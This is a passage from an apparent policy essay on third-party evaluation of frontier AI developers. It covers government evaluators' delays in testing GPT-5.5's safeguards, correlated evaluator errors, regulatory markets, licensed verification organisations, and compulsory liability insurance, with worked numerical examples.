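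Developers can change a system faster than evaluators can test it. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its own tests showed the final version blocked every verified serious attempt to get around them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with strong technical staff, couldn't properly test that final version. Outsiders therefore had to take OpenAI's word that the final safeguards worked.

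GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. That would reduce the delay, but Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks and Apollo's only four months. Continuous work would take more qualified people. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit work they don't understand.

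Hiring several evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. If two evaluators each miss half of all breaches independently, together they miss a quarter. If both rely on logs that leave out the same breaches, the second evaluator adds almost nothing. The agency should therefore ask each evaluator which records it used and who selected them.

These objections are good reasons to give an outside evaluator's clean report less weight, but weaker reasons to prefer the developer's own word. The developer's staff use many of the same imperfect tests and also gain from a favourable answer. Developers know their systems better than outsiders do, so their reports of problems deserve a lot of weight. An outsider's report is most useful when the developer claims there are no problems.

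### Making the judge pay for mistakes

An evaluator that wrongly approves a system usually keeps its fee, but licensed private regulators would have more to lose. Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI scholar and one of California's four experts, has proposed regulatory markets, in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators and the government holds those regulators to safety targets. She argues that private regulators are closer to the technology than government agencies, and that competition would push them to improve their methods.

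The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would make the largest developers hire licensed verification organisations. Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state can approve up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still choose and pay their verifiers under such schemes. Competition could then reward the most lenient verifier, as it did among rating agencies. Losing a licence is a serious threat only if the government finds out about bad approvals and is willing to act.

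AI Frontiers' essay argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer risks its own money on its assessment. Suppose Developer A has a 2% chance each year of causing 100 million in damage. An insurer covering that damage would pay 2 million a year on average. If it believes A's assurances, assumes the chance is 1%, and charges 1.2 million, it loses 0.8 million a year on average. The insurer therefore has a reason to test A's claims before setting a price and to keep checking them afterwards.

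However, an insurer that sets its price too low may not discover the mistake for a long time. If the risk of a claim is 2% a year, the insurer has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and the policy will look profitable throughout. Insurers have as little data on rare AI disasters as everyone else. A manager who earns a bonus for selling policies this year might also accept weak evidence, so even an evaluator with money at stake may need checking.

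Insurance also covers only part of a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance each year of 10 billion in damage and the policy pays at most 500 million, the insurer expects to pay 5 million a year while the expected damage is 100 million. Its financial stake is therefore only a twentieth of the expected harm. It would pay even less if courts didn't hold the developer liable or if the policy excluded that kind of accident.

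For ordinary outages, the agency could require both developers to insure against the same losses and compare the premiums. If insurers quoted 2 million a year for Developer A and 5 million for Developer B, they would be risking their own money on the view that A is safer. Part of the difference might only reflect B's short record, so B should be able to lower its premium by letting the insurer test its agents.
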